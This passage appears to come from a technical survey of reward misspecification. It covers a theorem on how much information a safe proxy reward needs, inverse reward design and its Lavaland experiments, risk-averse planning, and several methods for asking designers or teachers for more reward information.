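*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies what happens when nothing limits the optimisation. It considers reward functions that score only outcomes, and it compares two baselines. The first is a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or of the principal's wishes. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and does little harm. The second is a highly capable agent optimising an arbitrary reward function. Such an agent could rearrange the world in ways nobody wants. The paper calls performance catastrophic if its expected value falls below a threshold V between these baselines.

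They prove that a proxy which avoids catastrophe must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward function:

(1/p) · [V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))]

Here b is the expected true reward from optimising the best arbitrary reward function, plus half a standard deviation. The number p describes how attainable outcomes are. Each outcome has a highest probability with which a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over possible environments, and p is the largest of these averages. The factor 1/p appears because the designer does not know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so the proxy has to identify a safe outcome and about 1/p alternatives.

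If V is 0.5, b is 0.01 and p is one in a billion, the proxy needs about 2.3 billion bits. One preference answer carries at most one bit, so people would need to give at least 2.3 billion answers. Stored as a computer file, the same information takes up only about 290 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues have much larger numbers in mind, perhaps terabytes for one outcome and millions or billions of outcomes. Their conclusion that a safe proxy is impractical depends on these figures, which are illustrations rather than measurements.

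The theorem also rests on strong assumptions:

- The agent knows its environment and finds the best policy for the proxy.
- The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about the environment.
- The true reward of an outcome is independent of how attainable outcomes are.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent of one another.

The theorem depends heavily on the last assumption, which means that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, so no short rule can describe what the principal wants. In the traffic simulation, by contrast, a short formula for commute time gives the true reward of every outcome. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by letting the agent generalise perfectly within known groups of similar outcomes, but the groups must still be independent of each other. The theorem therefore gives serious reason for concern when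 the principal's wishes are too complex to summarise, but it is much weaker evidence about tasks with a simple underlying goal.

A further theorem supports limiting optimisation. However few bits the designer can provide, optimising some proxy within that limit, with a strong enough KL penalty for departing from the best uninformed policies, does better in expectation than those policies. The theorem assumes only that some of these policies sometimes turn out better than others. The proof shows that a suitable proxy and penalty exist, but not how to find them.

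Limiting the agent also limits how useful it can be. Marklund and colleagues suggest an alternative in which the agent keeps updating its reward function as it works and asks the designer about outcomes it is uncertain about. Their first theorem does not cover this alternative.

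## Inverse reward design, the Bayesian reading of a single proxy

An agent can ask about uncertain outcomes, or avoid them, only if it can tell which outcomes are uncertain. Inverse reward design works this out from a single proxy and the environment the designer had in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the proxy as an observation about the true reward function rather than its definition. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a proxy when the behaviour it produces in that environment scores higher under the true reward function.

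"Inverse Reward Design" compares interpreting a proxy reward to ordinary conversation. A person who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that some are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Inverse reward design similarly takes into account which other proxies the designer could have written. Two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour in the designer's environment explain the proxy equally well, even if one of them is the proxy itself.

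### From a proxy to a posterior

Inverse reward design models the return of a trajectory as a weighted sum of its features, R(τ) = w·φ(τ). The designer writes the weights w_proxy, and the true weights w are unknown. The designer expects a robot with the proxy weights to plan well but imperfectly, following trajectory τ with probability proportional to exp(w_proxy·φ(τ)). The average features of these trajectories, φ(w_proxy), summarise the robot's behaviour under the proxy in the designer's environment.

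The probability that the designer writes this proxy is then

P(w_proxy | w) = exp(β w·φ(w_proxy)) / Z(w)

Here w·φ(w_proxy) is the expected true return of the behaviour that the proxy produces. The rationality constant β measures how good the designer is at choosing proxies. At β = 0 every proxy is equally likely, and as β grows the designer almost always writes one of the best. The normalising constant Z(w) adds up the numerator over every proxy v that the designer could have written:

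Z(w) = ∫ exp(β w·φ(v)) dv

Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

P(w | w_proxy) ∝ [exp(β w·φ(w_proxy)) / Z(w)] × P(w)

Suppose a robot earns 20 for reaching a target and loses 1 for every step. In the designer's environment, a four-step route crosses two squares of grass and a six-step route stays on dirt. The true penalty for each square of grass is either 0 or 2, with equal prior probability. To simplify the arithmetic, assume there are only two possible proxies, one under which the grass route scores higher and one under which the dirt route does, and that the robot always takes the higher-scoring route. The designer writes the proxy under which the dirt route scores higher.

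The dirt route has a true return of 14 under either candidate penalty, so the numerator is the same for both and their likelihoods differ only through Z(w). If the grass penalty is zero, the short route has a true return of 16, and a competent designer would probably have written the other proxy. If the penalty is 2 per square, the short route's true return is only 12. At β = 1, the probability of this proxy is 12% in the first case and 88% in the second, so the posterior probability of the higher penalty is 88%. It would be 73% at β = 0.5 and 99.8% at β = 3.

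Z(w) also makes the posterior hard to compute. It is an integral over every possible proxy, and computing φ(v) for each one means solving a planning problem. A method can reuse each φ(v), but it has to recompute the integral for every candidate w. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations.

One approximation replaces the integral with a sum over a finite sample of proxies. "Inverse Reward Design" reports that adding the candidate w to this sample helped. This is probably because no behaviour scores higher under w than the behaviour w produces, and the highest scores dominate a sum of exponentials. If the sample contained only proxies whose behaviour scores badly under w, Z(w) would be too small and the posterior would overrate w.

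The other approximation sums over trajectories instead of proxies:

Z(w) ≈ (∫ exp(w·φ(τ)) dτ)^β

This turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out how it would behave in the designer's environment if it followed the proxy, then treats that behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times. At β = 3, the proxy in the grass example counts as three demonstrations of the dirt route. Each demonstration multiplies the odds of the higher penalty by e², or about 7.4, so the three together again give it a probability of 99.8%.

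One conference reviewer found Z(w) confusing and raised the paper's score after Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explained it. A method can ignore the normalising constant in Bayes' rule, an integral over true reward functions, because it is the same for every candidate. Z(w) differs between candidates, and in the grass example all the evidence comes from Z(w).

### Crossing the lava

The robot now moves to a new environment, where the direct route takes five steps and crosses one square of lava, while a detour over dirt takes nine steps. The true weight for lava is −10, 0 or +10, each equally likely under the prior.

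The designer's environment had no lava, so every trajectory there has a lava count of zero. The lava weight is therefore multiplied by zero in both the numerator and Z(w), so all three candidates make the proxy equally likely. Each keeps a posterior probability of one third, whatever weight the proxy gives lava.

| True weight for lava | Return from crossing | Return from the detour |
|---|---|---|
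| −10 | 5 | 11 |
| 0 | 15 | 11 |
| +10 | 25 | 11 |
| Average | 15 | 11 |
| Worst case | 5 | 11 |

Given the same posterior, an agent that maximises expected return uses the average lava weight, 0, and crosses the lava, while a risk-averse agent that compares worst cases takes the detour.

The first agent's choice is an instance of the result of Ramachandran and Amir that, because expected return is linear in the rewards, the best policy for a posterior is the best policy for its mean. With φ(π) for the average features of a policy's trajectories, the proof takes one line:

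E[J_w(π)] = E[w·φ(π)] = E[w]·φ(π) = J_E[w](π)

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) gives a proof that does not require features. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) plans with the posterior mean because it is simple, and notes that this ignores the remaining uncertainty.

The posterior mean can still be a better reward function than the proxy. If the designer's terrain detector misclassified lava as the target, the proxy would give lava a reward of 20, while the posterior mean would give it 0. In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell said that maximising expected return will not differ much from following the proxy literally, though it changes some things. Maximising expected return amounts to assuming that whatever the designer never considered has its prior value.

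The mean also differs from the most probable reward function. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, reports Choi and Kim's warning that the best policy for the posterior mean may be inconsistent with the expert's behaviour, because the average includes many reward functions that do not fit that behaviour. This objection is fair if the aim is to explain what the expert did, but weaker if the aim is to act well. Suppose one of two equally likely reward functions gives road A 10 and road B −20, the other reverses these values, and both give road C 0. The average reward is −5 for A and B and 0 for C, so C is a sensible choice for someone who can't tell which reward function is right, even though it is not the best road under either.

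A posterior can therefore improve on its mean only through caution, asking, or learning more later. The one-line proof fails in the last two cases because the agent's behaviour depends on evidence about w, so φ(π) is no longer the same for every w. If the robot could learn the true lava weight before choosing a route, it would take the detour if the weight were −10 and cross the lava otherwise, for an average return of 17 instead of 15.

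### Planning for the worst case

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rely on caution. They draw a set of weights w₁, w₂ and so on from the posterior and choose the trajectory with the best worst case:

maximise over τ: min over i of wᵢ·φ(τ)

Liu and colleagues also plan for the worst case, but they select candidate reward functions by their correlation with the proxy under a reference policy. Inverse reward design draws its candidates from a posterior, so the ones the robot considers depend on the designer's environment and the prior.

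A stricter version takes the minimum separately at each step. Suppose the sample contains two candidates, one that gives lava −10 and ice +10, and another that reverses these values. A path that crosses one square of each has a return of 0 from these squares under both candidates, so it looks harmless. Taking the minimum at each step instead gives −20. The full posterior may well include a candidate under which both terrains are bad, which the small sample missed. With five new terrains, each equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, a sampled candidate has a one in three chance of assigning −10 to any given terrain, but only a 1 in 243 chance of assigning −10 to all five. In a preliminary comparison, the step-by-step version was much more robust, and the researchers suspect that these missed candidates are the reason.

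The number of samples therefore affects how cautious the robot is. If the lava weight has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, the lowest of 10 samples is about −15 on average and the lowest of 1,000 is about −32. If a detour took 20 extra steps, a robot with 10 samples would usually cross the lava and a robot with 1,000 would usually go around. The designer ought to choose the degree of caution deliberately, but here it depends on a computational setting.

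Worst-case planning is also sensitive to arbitrary constants in the candidate reward functions. Adding a constant to every trajectory's return under one candidate changes neither that candidate's ranking of trajectories nor how well it explains the proxy. Suppose the candidate with a lava weight of −10 also adds 20 to the return of every route. Crossing the lava now earns 25, 15 or 25 under the three candidates, and the detour earns 31, 11 or 11. The worst case is 15 for crossing and 11 for the detour, so the robot crosses the lava only because of the added constant.

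Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the first attempt at risk-averse planning failed completely for this reason, and that it took a long time to work out why. The remedy is to subtract from each candidate's returns the value cᵢ that the same candidate gives to some reference point. The researchers tried three:

- The value of the starting state. The robot then tends to stay where it is when it is very uncertain.
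- The value of the behaviour that the proxy produced in the designer's environment. The robot then tries to reproduce that behaviour.
- log ∫ exp(wᵢ·φ(τ)) dτ, which compares a trajectory with all the others available under the same candidate.

The value of the earlier behaviour worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, and they expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

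The reference point determines what the robot does when it doesn't know what to do, and it can't be derived from the posterior. Filan worried that a robot that interprets its instructions would be harder to predict than one that follows them literally. Hadfield-Menell replied, in part, that a designer can use the reference point to specify predictable behaviour. That only helps if the behaviour is safe in the robot's surroundings. Staying still, for example, is safe on a lawn but can be dangerous on a highway.

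### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid in which a robot moves in four directions towards a target. The designer's maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers compared the share of runs in which the robot touched lava for a robot that followed the proxy literally and for robots that combined risk-averse planning with one of the two approximations of Z(w).

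In the simplest task, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava, and the proxy's weights were chosen at random. The worked example has the same setup.

A second task modelled reward hacking with two sensors, each with its own features for dirt, grass and target. The sensors always agreed in the designer's environment, but on the test maps lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. If the proxy relies entirely on the first sensor, a robot that takes the proxy literally goes to the lava whenever the lava is closer than the target. A reward function that relies on the second sensor would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the posterior gives it the same weight as the proxy. The worst-case planner therefore heads for the real target, which registers as the target on both sensors.

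The other two tasks removed the lava feature. Each terrain instead produced 50 numbers, drawn from a Gaussian distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer wanted to assign +1 to the target, +0.1 to dirt and −0.2 to grass, and did not think of lava. In one task, the researchers fitted a linear reward function to 1,000 examples of the three known terrains. In the other, they trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and based the proxy on the label.

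With separate features for each terrain, inverse reward design greatly reduced contact with lava in both tasks, and it did about as well with the 50 raw numbers. Every method did much worse with the classifier. The classifier labels each lava square separately, so it has a fair chance of mistaking at least one for the target, which is enough to attract a robot that takes the proxy reward literally. Inverse reward design did worse because it had to explain behaviour that depended on the classifier's labels using weights on the raw numbers, and the labels are not a linear function of those numbers.

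No robot in the experiments combined the posterior with ordinary expected-return planning, so the results do not separate the benefit of the posterior from the benefit of caution. The unforeseen terrain was always harmful, which favours a cautious robot. The only outcome measured was contact with lava, so a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score. The researchers chose their planning method by comparing the options on the first two tasks, so the results on those tasks are probably somewhat inflated.

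The conference reviewers liked the idea but had reservations about the evidence. One called the tasks toy problems and wanted a real task with a reward function from a person. Another asked what to do about the prior, which the submitted paper did not discuss. Two complained that the results chart had an unlabeled vertical axis and unexplained error bars.

The choice of prior matters because it alone determines the value of anything the designer never considered. If the only candidate values for lava were −10 and 0, crossing would return 10 on average, and even an agent that maximised expected return would take the detour.

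### The price of caution

A risk-averse robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold that the designer did not foresee. In the lava example, the detour reduces the return by 4 on average. A robot that met many unfamiliar but harmless things would lose return this way each time, and might end up doing very little.

In the interview, Hadfield-Menell mainly defended caution as a substitute for knowledge that the prior leaves out. Unforeseen things are sometimes catastrophic, but the Gaussian prior in the experiments, which Hadfield-Menell called lazy, makes extreme values very rare. Filan pointed out that making extremes more common would not be enough if the prior stayed symmetric. If the lava weight is equally likely to be −100, 0 or +100, the average is still 0 and the robot still crosses the lava. Changing +100 to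 +10 lowers the average to −30, so the robot takes the detour without any special rule for caution.

Hadfield-Menell agreed, but thought that at that point it might be easier to change the objective than to keep adjusting the prior. This is reasonable in practice, because a designer who knows that surprises are more often terrible than wonderful can express this roughly through risk aversion, without putting numbers on it. The case for risk aversion therefore depends on the environment, since an agent that avoids risk where surprises are mostly harmless just misses opportunities.

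Some other methods make a robot cautious by penalising changes it cannot undo. As Hadfield-Menell explained, such a robot would avoid lava if crossing it had irreversible effects, but not merely because the designer had left lava out of the reward function.

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (2021) keeps ordinary expected-return planning but uses a broader distribution over reward functions when the evidence may be misspecified. It finds that every method it considers must trade conservatism against informativeness, so a broader posterior does not fully solve the problem.

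Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that using the posterior well would depend mainly on asking the designer follow-up questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops that idea. One answer from the designer about the pot of gold would remove the agent's reason to avoid it.

### Features for things nobody foresaw

The worked example includes a weight for lava even though the designer never thought of lava, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede is unrealistic. A robot can be uncertain about lava only if its features distinguish lava from what it already knows. If lava and dirt gave identical readings, the robot would be as confident about lava as it is about dirt.

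The method needs only inputs in which the unforeseen thing looks different, not a name for it. In the tasks with 50 raw numbers, nobody gave the robot a lava feature, but lava produced different readings from the other terrains. Roughly speaking, three known terrains can pin down only a few combinations of the 50 weights, so the candidate reward functions can still disagree widely about lava.

Even when lava's inputs differ from those of known terrains, the robot may not be uncertain about its reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot that sees terrain only as red, green and blue values. A linear reward function then has three weights, and the three known terrains could fix all of them. The robot would infer lava's reward from its colour with little uncertainty, and that reward would be unrelated to how dangerous lava is. The prior has to include something close to the true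 reward function, and here it does not.

A richer set of reward functions would help in principle. *Active Inverse Reward Design* assumes only a prior over the true reward functions and a feasible way to compute an approximate posterior. But even in a small grid with linear rewards, the experiments required solving a planning problem for each reward function considered. The classifier task suggests performance can drop quickly once the proxy is no longer a linear function of the robot's inputs.

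### Proxies that fail where the designer tested them

Inverse reward design assumes that the proxy works reasonably well in the designer's environment. In the highway example, the proxy is mean speed, and the true reward function is equally likely to be mean speed or commute time. If the designer was thinking of a highway without a ramp, both candidates lead to much the same driving, so commute time is still plausible when the robot first meets a ramp. If the designer's highway already had the ramp, the proxy makes the robot block it, which counts in the model as evidence that the designer wanted the ramp blocked. Suppose β = 1 and the returns from blocking and merging differ by 2, with blocking better under mean speed and merging better under commute time. The posterior probability of mean speed then rises from 50% to 88%.

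The evidence about real designers is mixed. Knox and colleagues asked researchers who had published on self-driving cars how they had designed their reward functions. All eight teams that described their process had adjusted the function by trial and error until the learning algorithm produced a satisfactory policy. This fits the assumption well, and Hadfield-Menell justified it to Filan in the same way, saying that designers keep revising a reward function until the behaviour suits the environment they are working in.

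Trial and error tests only the behaviour that one learning algorithm finds. Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings for a simple grid task, in which an agent has to drink before it can eat. They found that 68% of the experts wrote a reward function overfitted to their choice of algorithm or settings, and 53% wrote one whose best policy differed significantly from what they wanted. These failures occurred in the environment the experts were designing for.

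Booth and colleagues regard their findings as support for inverse reward design, because they show that people's reward functions are better understood as observations than as exact specifications. The findings do support the general idea, but they give less support to the particular model in Lavaland, which assumes that the robot the designer watched was planning almost optimally for the proxy. If the designer instead watched a partly trained agent behave well, the model links the proxy to behaviour that the designer never saw.

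The definition of inverse reward design allows any model of the robot, including the designer's actual learning algorithm. Using that algorithm would deal with overfitting in principle, but computing Z(w) would then require a separate training run for each proxy.

The constant β allows for mistakes. A lower β weakens the inference from the blocked ramp, but the inference is still in the wrong direction at any β above zero. The model also treats mistakes as independent and random, whereas the experts Booth and colleagues observed shared the habit of judging actions one at a time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic errors and tests with human designers to future work.

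The robot also has to know which environment the designer had in mind. Hadfield-Menell described two ways to understand this. It can be the environment where the designer tested the robot, such as a warehouse full of mock living rooms, in which case a company can record it. Or it can be the designer's mental picture of where the robot will work, which the robot would have to infer. If the robot wrongly assumes that the designer considered lava, it will trust an arbitrary reward value for lava, and if it makes the opposite mistake, it will avoid it even though the designer had already evaluated it.

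In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), an algorithm picks additional environments to show a simulated designer, and the resulting posterior mean outperforms the proxy. One useful environment was an almost empty road with two human-driven cars. It was easy by a simple measure of difficulty, but the self-driving car crashed there.

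## Asking the designer for more proxies, answers or expectations

A designer who tests a robot in several environments usually has to write one proxy that works in all of them. This can be frustrating, because a change that corrects the robot's behaviour in one environment often spoils it in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* instead lets the designer write a separate proxy for each environment, and the robot treats every proxy as evidence about the same true reward function.

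### Combining separate proxies

Averaging the weights of separate proxies would not work. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, and the first environment has a shortcut over one square of grass that saves two steps. The designer wants the robot to stay off grass, so she gives grass a weight of −3 and leaves gravel at 0 because this environment has none. The second environment has gravel in place of grass, so she gives gravel −3 and leaves grass at 0. The weights average −1.5 for each terrain, so a robot using these averages would take both shortcuts.

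The method, called independent reward design, multiplies likelihoods instead. If the designer writes proxies w₁ to w_N for environments M₁ to M_N, the posterior for the true weights w is

P(w | w₁, …, w_N) ∝ P(w₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(w_N | w, M_N) × P(w)

Each likelihood comes from applying the inverse reward design model to the environment for which the designer wrote that proxy. The first gives evidence only about grass, because no route in that environment crosses gravel, and the second gives evidence only about gravel.

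The formula assumes that the designer writes each proxy independently, given the true reward function. If the designer copies a mistaken weight from one environment to the next, this assumption fails and the posterior becomes too confident.

### A user study of specification effort

The researchers tested the method in two studies with people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each participant wrote both a separate proxy for each environment and a joint proxy for all of them. The interface showed the path that a hidden reward function produced, and participants moved sliders to set weights that would make the robot follow it.

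In the first study, 30 people set the weights for five terrains on five grid maps, none of which contained every terrain. In the second, 60 people set four weights for a moving robot arm in simulation, one each for its distance from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table.

Averaged over both studies, writing separate proxies took 51.4% less time than the joint method, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. In the grid study, the average ease rating was 5.49 for separate proxies and 2.35 for the joint method. The resulting reward functions also led to 69.8% less regret, or shortfall from the best possible return, in new environments. Everyone in the grid study wrote the separate proxies first, so any benefit from practice went to the joint method.

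Independent reward design changes both what the designer writes and how the robot interprets it. To separate these effects, the researchers also computed a posterior from each joint proxy, using that proxy in every term of the formula. Planning with this posterior reduced regret in the grid study, but separate proxies still did significantly better in both studies. Part of the gain in the grid study therefore came from Bayesian inference, and the rest from the information in the separate proxies. The robot always planned with the posterior mean, so none of the gain came from caution.

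Three further experiments on grid maps, each with 80 people, tested when the method helps. It worked best when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. The two methods performed about equally when each map contained only two terrains or all five. Regret was lower with separate proxies for three, five, seven and nine maps, but the reduction in time was significant only with five.

Another experiment varied how many reward functions would produce the desired path on a map. Participants took less time on maps with many such functions, because a suitable one was easier to find. But these maps also led to higher regret, since many of the functions that fit them work badly elsewhere. An environment that is easy to write a proxy for can therefore provide little evidence about the true reward function.

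The participants also had less to do than a real designer, who has to decide what the robot should do before turning that behaviour into numbers. The studies measured only the effort of turning the behaviour into numbers.

The posterior can also guide the choice of environments. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* picks the next environment by how much information it is expected to give about the true reward function. In a study, 14 robotics experts from the researchers' own institution designed rewards for a simulated car over four rounds. Picking environments this way led to fewer violations, such as collisions or driving off the road, than picking them at random or picking the most crowded roads. All three approaches asked for the same number of proxies, so the gain came from using the distribution to choose environments. The experts also saw failures that a count of violations would miss,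 such as near-collisions.

### Choosing among a few proxies

A proxy that works well in its environment mainly provides evidence about the best behaviour there, so it can leave out preferences that don't affect that behaviour. *Active Inverse Reward Design* gives the example of Alice, who wants a program to buy cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Her first proxy only penalises price, and the program picks a $6 flight with a stop. After she adds a penalty for stops, it picks a $7 nonstop flight, the one she wants. She forgets to penalise overnight flights because the program has never wrongly picked one. Later it buys a cheap overnight flight when she would have preferred a daytime one.

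Inverse reward design cannot recover the missing penalty, because the $7 flight was the best choice in the first environment whatever the penalty was. In the active method, Alice instead chooses between two proxies that both ignore stops. One leads to an $8 daytime flight and the other to a $6 overnight flight. Neither is her favourite, but if she chooses the first, she probably values avoiding an overnight flight at more than $2.

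The method selects the question with the highest expected information:

information = H(answer) − average of H(answer | r) over the posterior

H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable an answer is. It is 1 bit when two answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is now, and the second measures how unpredictable it would still be if the agent knew the true reward function r.

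Suppose the penalty for flying overnight is equally likely to be $0 or $3, and the two flights differ only in price and time of day. At β = 1, Alice chooses the $8 flight 12% of the time if the penalty is $0 and 73% of the time if it is $3. Her answer has an entropy of 0.98 bits. Because her choices are noisy, an average of 0.68 bits would remain even if the penalty were known. The question therefore provides the difference, 0.30 bits, as information about the penalty. A choice between two equally good flights has an entropy of 1 bit, but all of it is noise, so that question provides no information.

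Questions that offer the designer only a few proxies have two advantages. First, they can reveal more about the designer's preferences. A designer who always picks the best of ten proxies gives the same answer every time, but comparing them in pairs can show which of about 3.6 million possible rankings the designer holds. Second, the normalising constant Z takes little compute, because it is a sum over only the proxies on offer. The researchers calculated the behaviour of each candidate proxy in advance, so the agent had no planning problems to solve between questions.

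They also tested questions in which the designer adjusts only one to three weights while the others stay fixed. These questions take more computation, but a designer can more easily see what changing a single weight does than compare proxies that differ in many ways.

In the experiments, a program played the designer in a flight-shopping task and in a grid where the agent should approach some objects and avoid others. The program answered 20 questions per run, and the researchers measured regret in 100 new environments. They also had it choose repeatedly from the full set of proxies, as in ordinary inverse reward design. Choosing from the full set gave lower regret after one question, but small questions did better after as few as five, even when the method picked them at random.

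Repeating the full question did not close the gap, so the first gain came from a different kind of information, about suboptimal behaviour. Selecting questions by expected information rather than at random then substantially reduced regret, and often identified the true reward function exactly. This second gain came from the distribution, which the agent used to find what was still uncertain. The agent again planned with the posterior mean, so caution did not contribute.

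This is weaker evidence than the user study on separate proxies. The program made exactly the kind of random errors that the method assumes, and it answered large questions as accurately as small ones. People might find it hard to compare two proxies that both lead to bad behaviour.

The agent can also become confident about the wrong reward function. In one test, the true reward function depended on combinations of features, but the prior allowed only weighted sums of single features. The posterior became narrow, so the agent had little reason to ask more questions, but regret stayed high. A prior that included the combinations solved the problem, even though the designer still answered questions about weighted sums of single features.

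These questions also cannot reveal the weight of something missing from the training environment, such as lava. The designer would have to see an environment with lava in it.

### A mistaken picture of the robot

A designer can also write a proxy that would work well for the robot the designer imagines but fails on the real one. *Expectation Alignment* represents the designer's beliefs as a second model of the environment, which can be wrong about what the robot can do and where its actions lead. The designer has expectations about which states the robot will visit or avoid, and picks a reward function that would satisfy them in the second model. The paper calls the function misspecified if some optimal policy in the real environment violates an expectation.

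In its main example, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the designer has mixed them up. Any reward that makes the robot press the switch the designer believes is safe leads to the unsafe state. The designer would reject a reward that makes the robot press the other switch, even though it would work. The paper concludes that there may be no single true reward function for both the real environment and the one the designer believes in, and that this rules out methods such as inverse reward design.

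This conclusion is too strong. The example works because the paper attaches rewards to state-action pairs and the robot cannot act in the end states, so it can earn a reward only by pressing a switch. If the designer could reward arrival in the safe state, the same reward function would be right in both environments. The paper's experiments attach rewards to states. If the robot knew the designer's mistaken model, inverse reward design could also use that model as the environment the designer had in mind.

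*Expectation Alignment* does assume that the robot knows it. The method covers two kinds of expectation, goal states that the robot must visit and forbidden states that it must avoid, and it has three steps:

1. Find every state that all optimal policies visit in the designer's model. Only these can be goals.
2. Find every state that no optimal policy visits in the designer's model. Only these can be forbidden.
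3. Look for a policy in the real environment that visits all the possible goals and avoids all the possible forbidden states. If there is none, ask the designer about the states that cause the conflict, and try again.

Suppose the designer believes a robot must pass through squares 1 to 5 of a corridor to reach its target in square 5. Each of these squares might be a goal, and every other square might be forbidden. But something blocks square 3, and the only detour runs through squares 6 and 7. The robot asks whether it needs to visit square 3 and whether it needs to avoid squares 6 and 7. If every answer is no, it takes the detour. If the designer wants it to avoid square 7, the robot can conclude that it cannot meet the designer's expectations. It never has to ask about squares that neither route uses.

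The robot can do each step with linear programs, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. (The paper prints the condition for visiting a known goal as a visit frequency of at least zero, which every policy satisfies. The frequency has to be above zero.)

The researchers tested the method on five kinds of grid, with at most 144 squares. The method asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, depending on the task, and took less than four minutes. By design, its policies violated no expectations, whereas a baseline that the paper labels inverse reward design violated between 0.9 and 6 on average. An earlier method for asking about side effects solved none of the tasks within 30 minutes.

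But this baseline computes no posterior. It gives a high reward to every possible goal and a negative reward to every possible forbidden state, then plans without asking any questions. The comparison therefore shows the value of asking questions, not the value of avoiding a distribution. The method's gain comes from the answers and from information about the designer's model. A program that was always right supplied the answers, and the method cannot recover from a wrong answer.

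People do make mistakes when they specify goals. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, questioned the common assumption that goals are easier to specify correctly than rewards. In their main study, 15 people without AI expertise watched videos of three simple tasks and specified each behaviour as both a goal and a reward function. About 47% of the reward functions were correct, compared with 18% of the goals. Participants often listed temporary steps as goals, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it later puts down.

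When new videos showed which facts stopped being true, five other participants got 73% of the goals and 67% of the rewards right. But goals were quicker in the main study, taking 82 seconds on average against 149 for rewards, and most participants found them easier. A designer answering the questions in *Expectation Alignment* could make the same mistake and insist that the robot visit a square that mattered only for the route the designer imagined.

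### Features that a teacher neglected

People who teach by demonstration also leave things out. Someone who guides a robot's arm to show it how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pay little attention to a nearby laptop. The cup then passes the laptop at varying distances, and the robot cannot infer whether the teacher doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't paying attention to it.

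Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe this with a separate attention level βᵢ for each feature:

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢwᵢφᵢ(τ))

Here wᵢ is the true weight of feature i and φᵢ(τ) is that feature's total along demonstration τ. Only the product βᵢwᵢ affects the demonstrations. If βᵢ is zero, they look the same whatever wᵢ is, so more demonstrations of the same kind would not help identify it.

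To look for features the teacher neglected, the robot first uses a language model to remove those that most people would consider irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple. It then measures how much each remaining feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with the variance in simulated demonstrations where the teacher either attended to the feature or ignored it. For example, if the observed variance is four times as likely when the teacher ignores the laptop, and both cases were equally likely beforehand, there is an 80% chance that the teacher neglected the laptop.

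The robot then says that it is uncertain about the laptop and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. When it fits the reward function, it gives the laptop a low attention level in the original demonstrations and a high one in the new ones, and does the opposite for the other features. The method uses probabilities to decide what to ask about, but it produces a point estimate of the reward function rather than a distribution over reward functions.

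In simulation, a robot arm received ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then up to five more. Asking about the features that the method identified as neglected generally recovered the true reward better than asking about random ones, and nearly as well as asking about the features that the simulated teacher had actually neglected. The random methods received the same number of demonstrations, so the gain came from asking about the right features, though it was smaller for some pairs of features.

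Merker and colleagues then tested the explanations with 12 people and a real robot arm. Each person gave new demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot carry out what it had learned, and after hearing which feature the robot was uncertain about. The robot always named the right feature, so the study did not test the method for finding neglected features.

The researchers measured the change in reward on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst test trajectories. Reward rose by 0.021 with an explanation, but fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after a robot demonstration. But only the demonstrations that followed an explanation had separate attention levels. When the researchers applied these levels in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Without these levels, reward also fell in the explanation condition,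 by 0.017.

The gain therefore depended on how the robot interpreted the new demonstrations. That interpretation was justified because the robot's explanation had asked people to attend to a particular feature. The explanation also changed people's behaviour, which varied more on the features the robot had not named. But some people responded to uncertainty about the laptop by keeping as far away from it as possible, while others seem to have shown a safe working distance. Explanations did not significantly reduce workload, and five people preferred hearing an explanation while five preferred watching the robot.

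In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) replace the new demonstrations with preferences and keep a distribution over the weights. An ordinary posterior from the original demonstrations can put high probability on the wrong weights for a neglected feature, and the first few questions then go towards correcting that error. Their method edits the posterior before asking any questions. It keeps what the demonstrations revealed about well-taught features, makes all weights for neglected features equally likely, and concentrates the probability for irrelevant features' weights near zero. Choosing the most informative question then leads to questions about the neglected features.

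In simulation, this edited prior did up to 30.8% better than the ordinary posterior when the robot could ask only a few questions. Both received the same number of answers, so the gain came from the distribution. In a user study, the edited prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and combining them worked better than using either alone.

When the robot gives an explanation, however, the model assumes that the person ignores every feature the robot did not name. If the robot names only the cup's distance from people, and someone rejects a path because the cup tilts, the robot will treat that answer as evidence about how close the cup should pass to people.

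## Posteriors and ensembles over learned reward models

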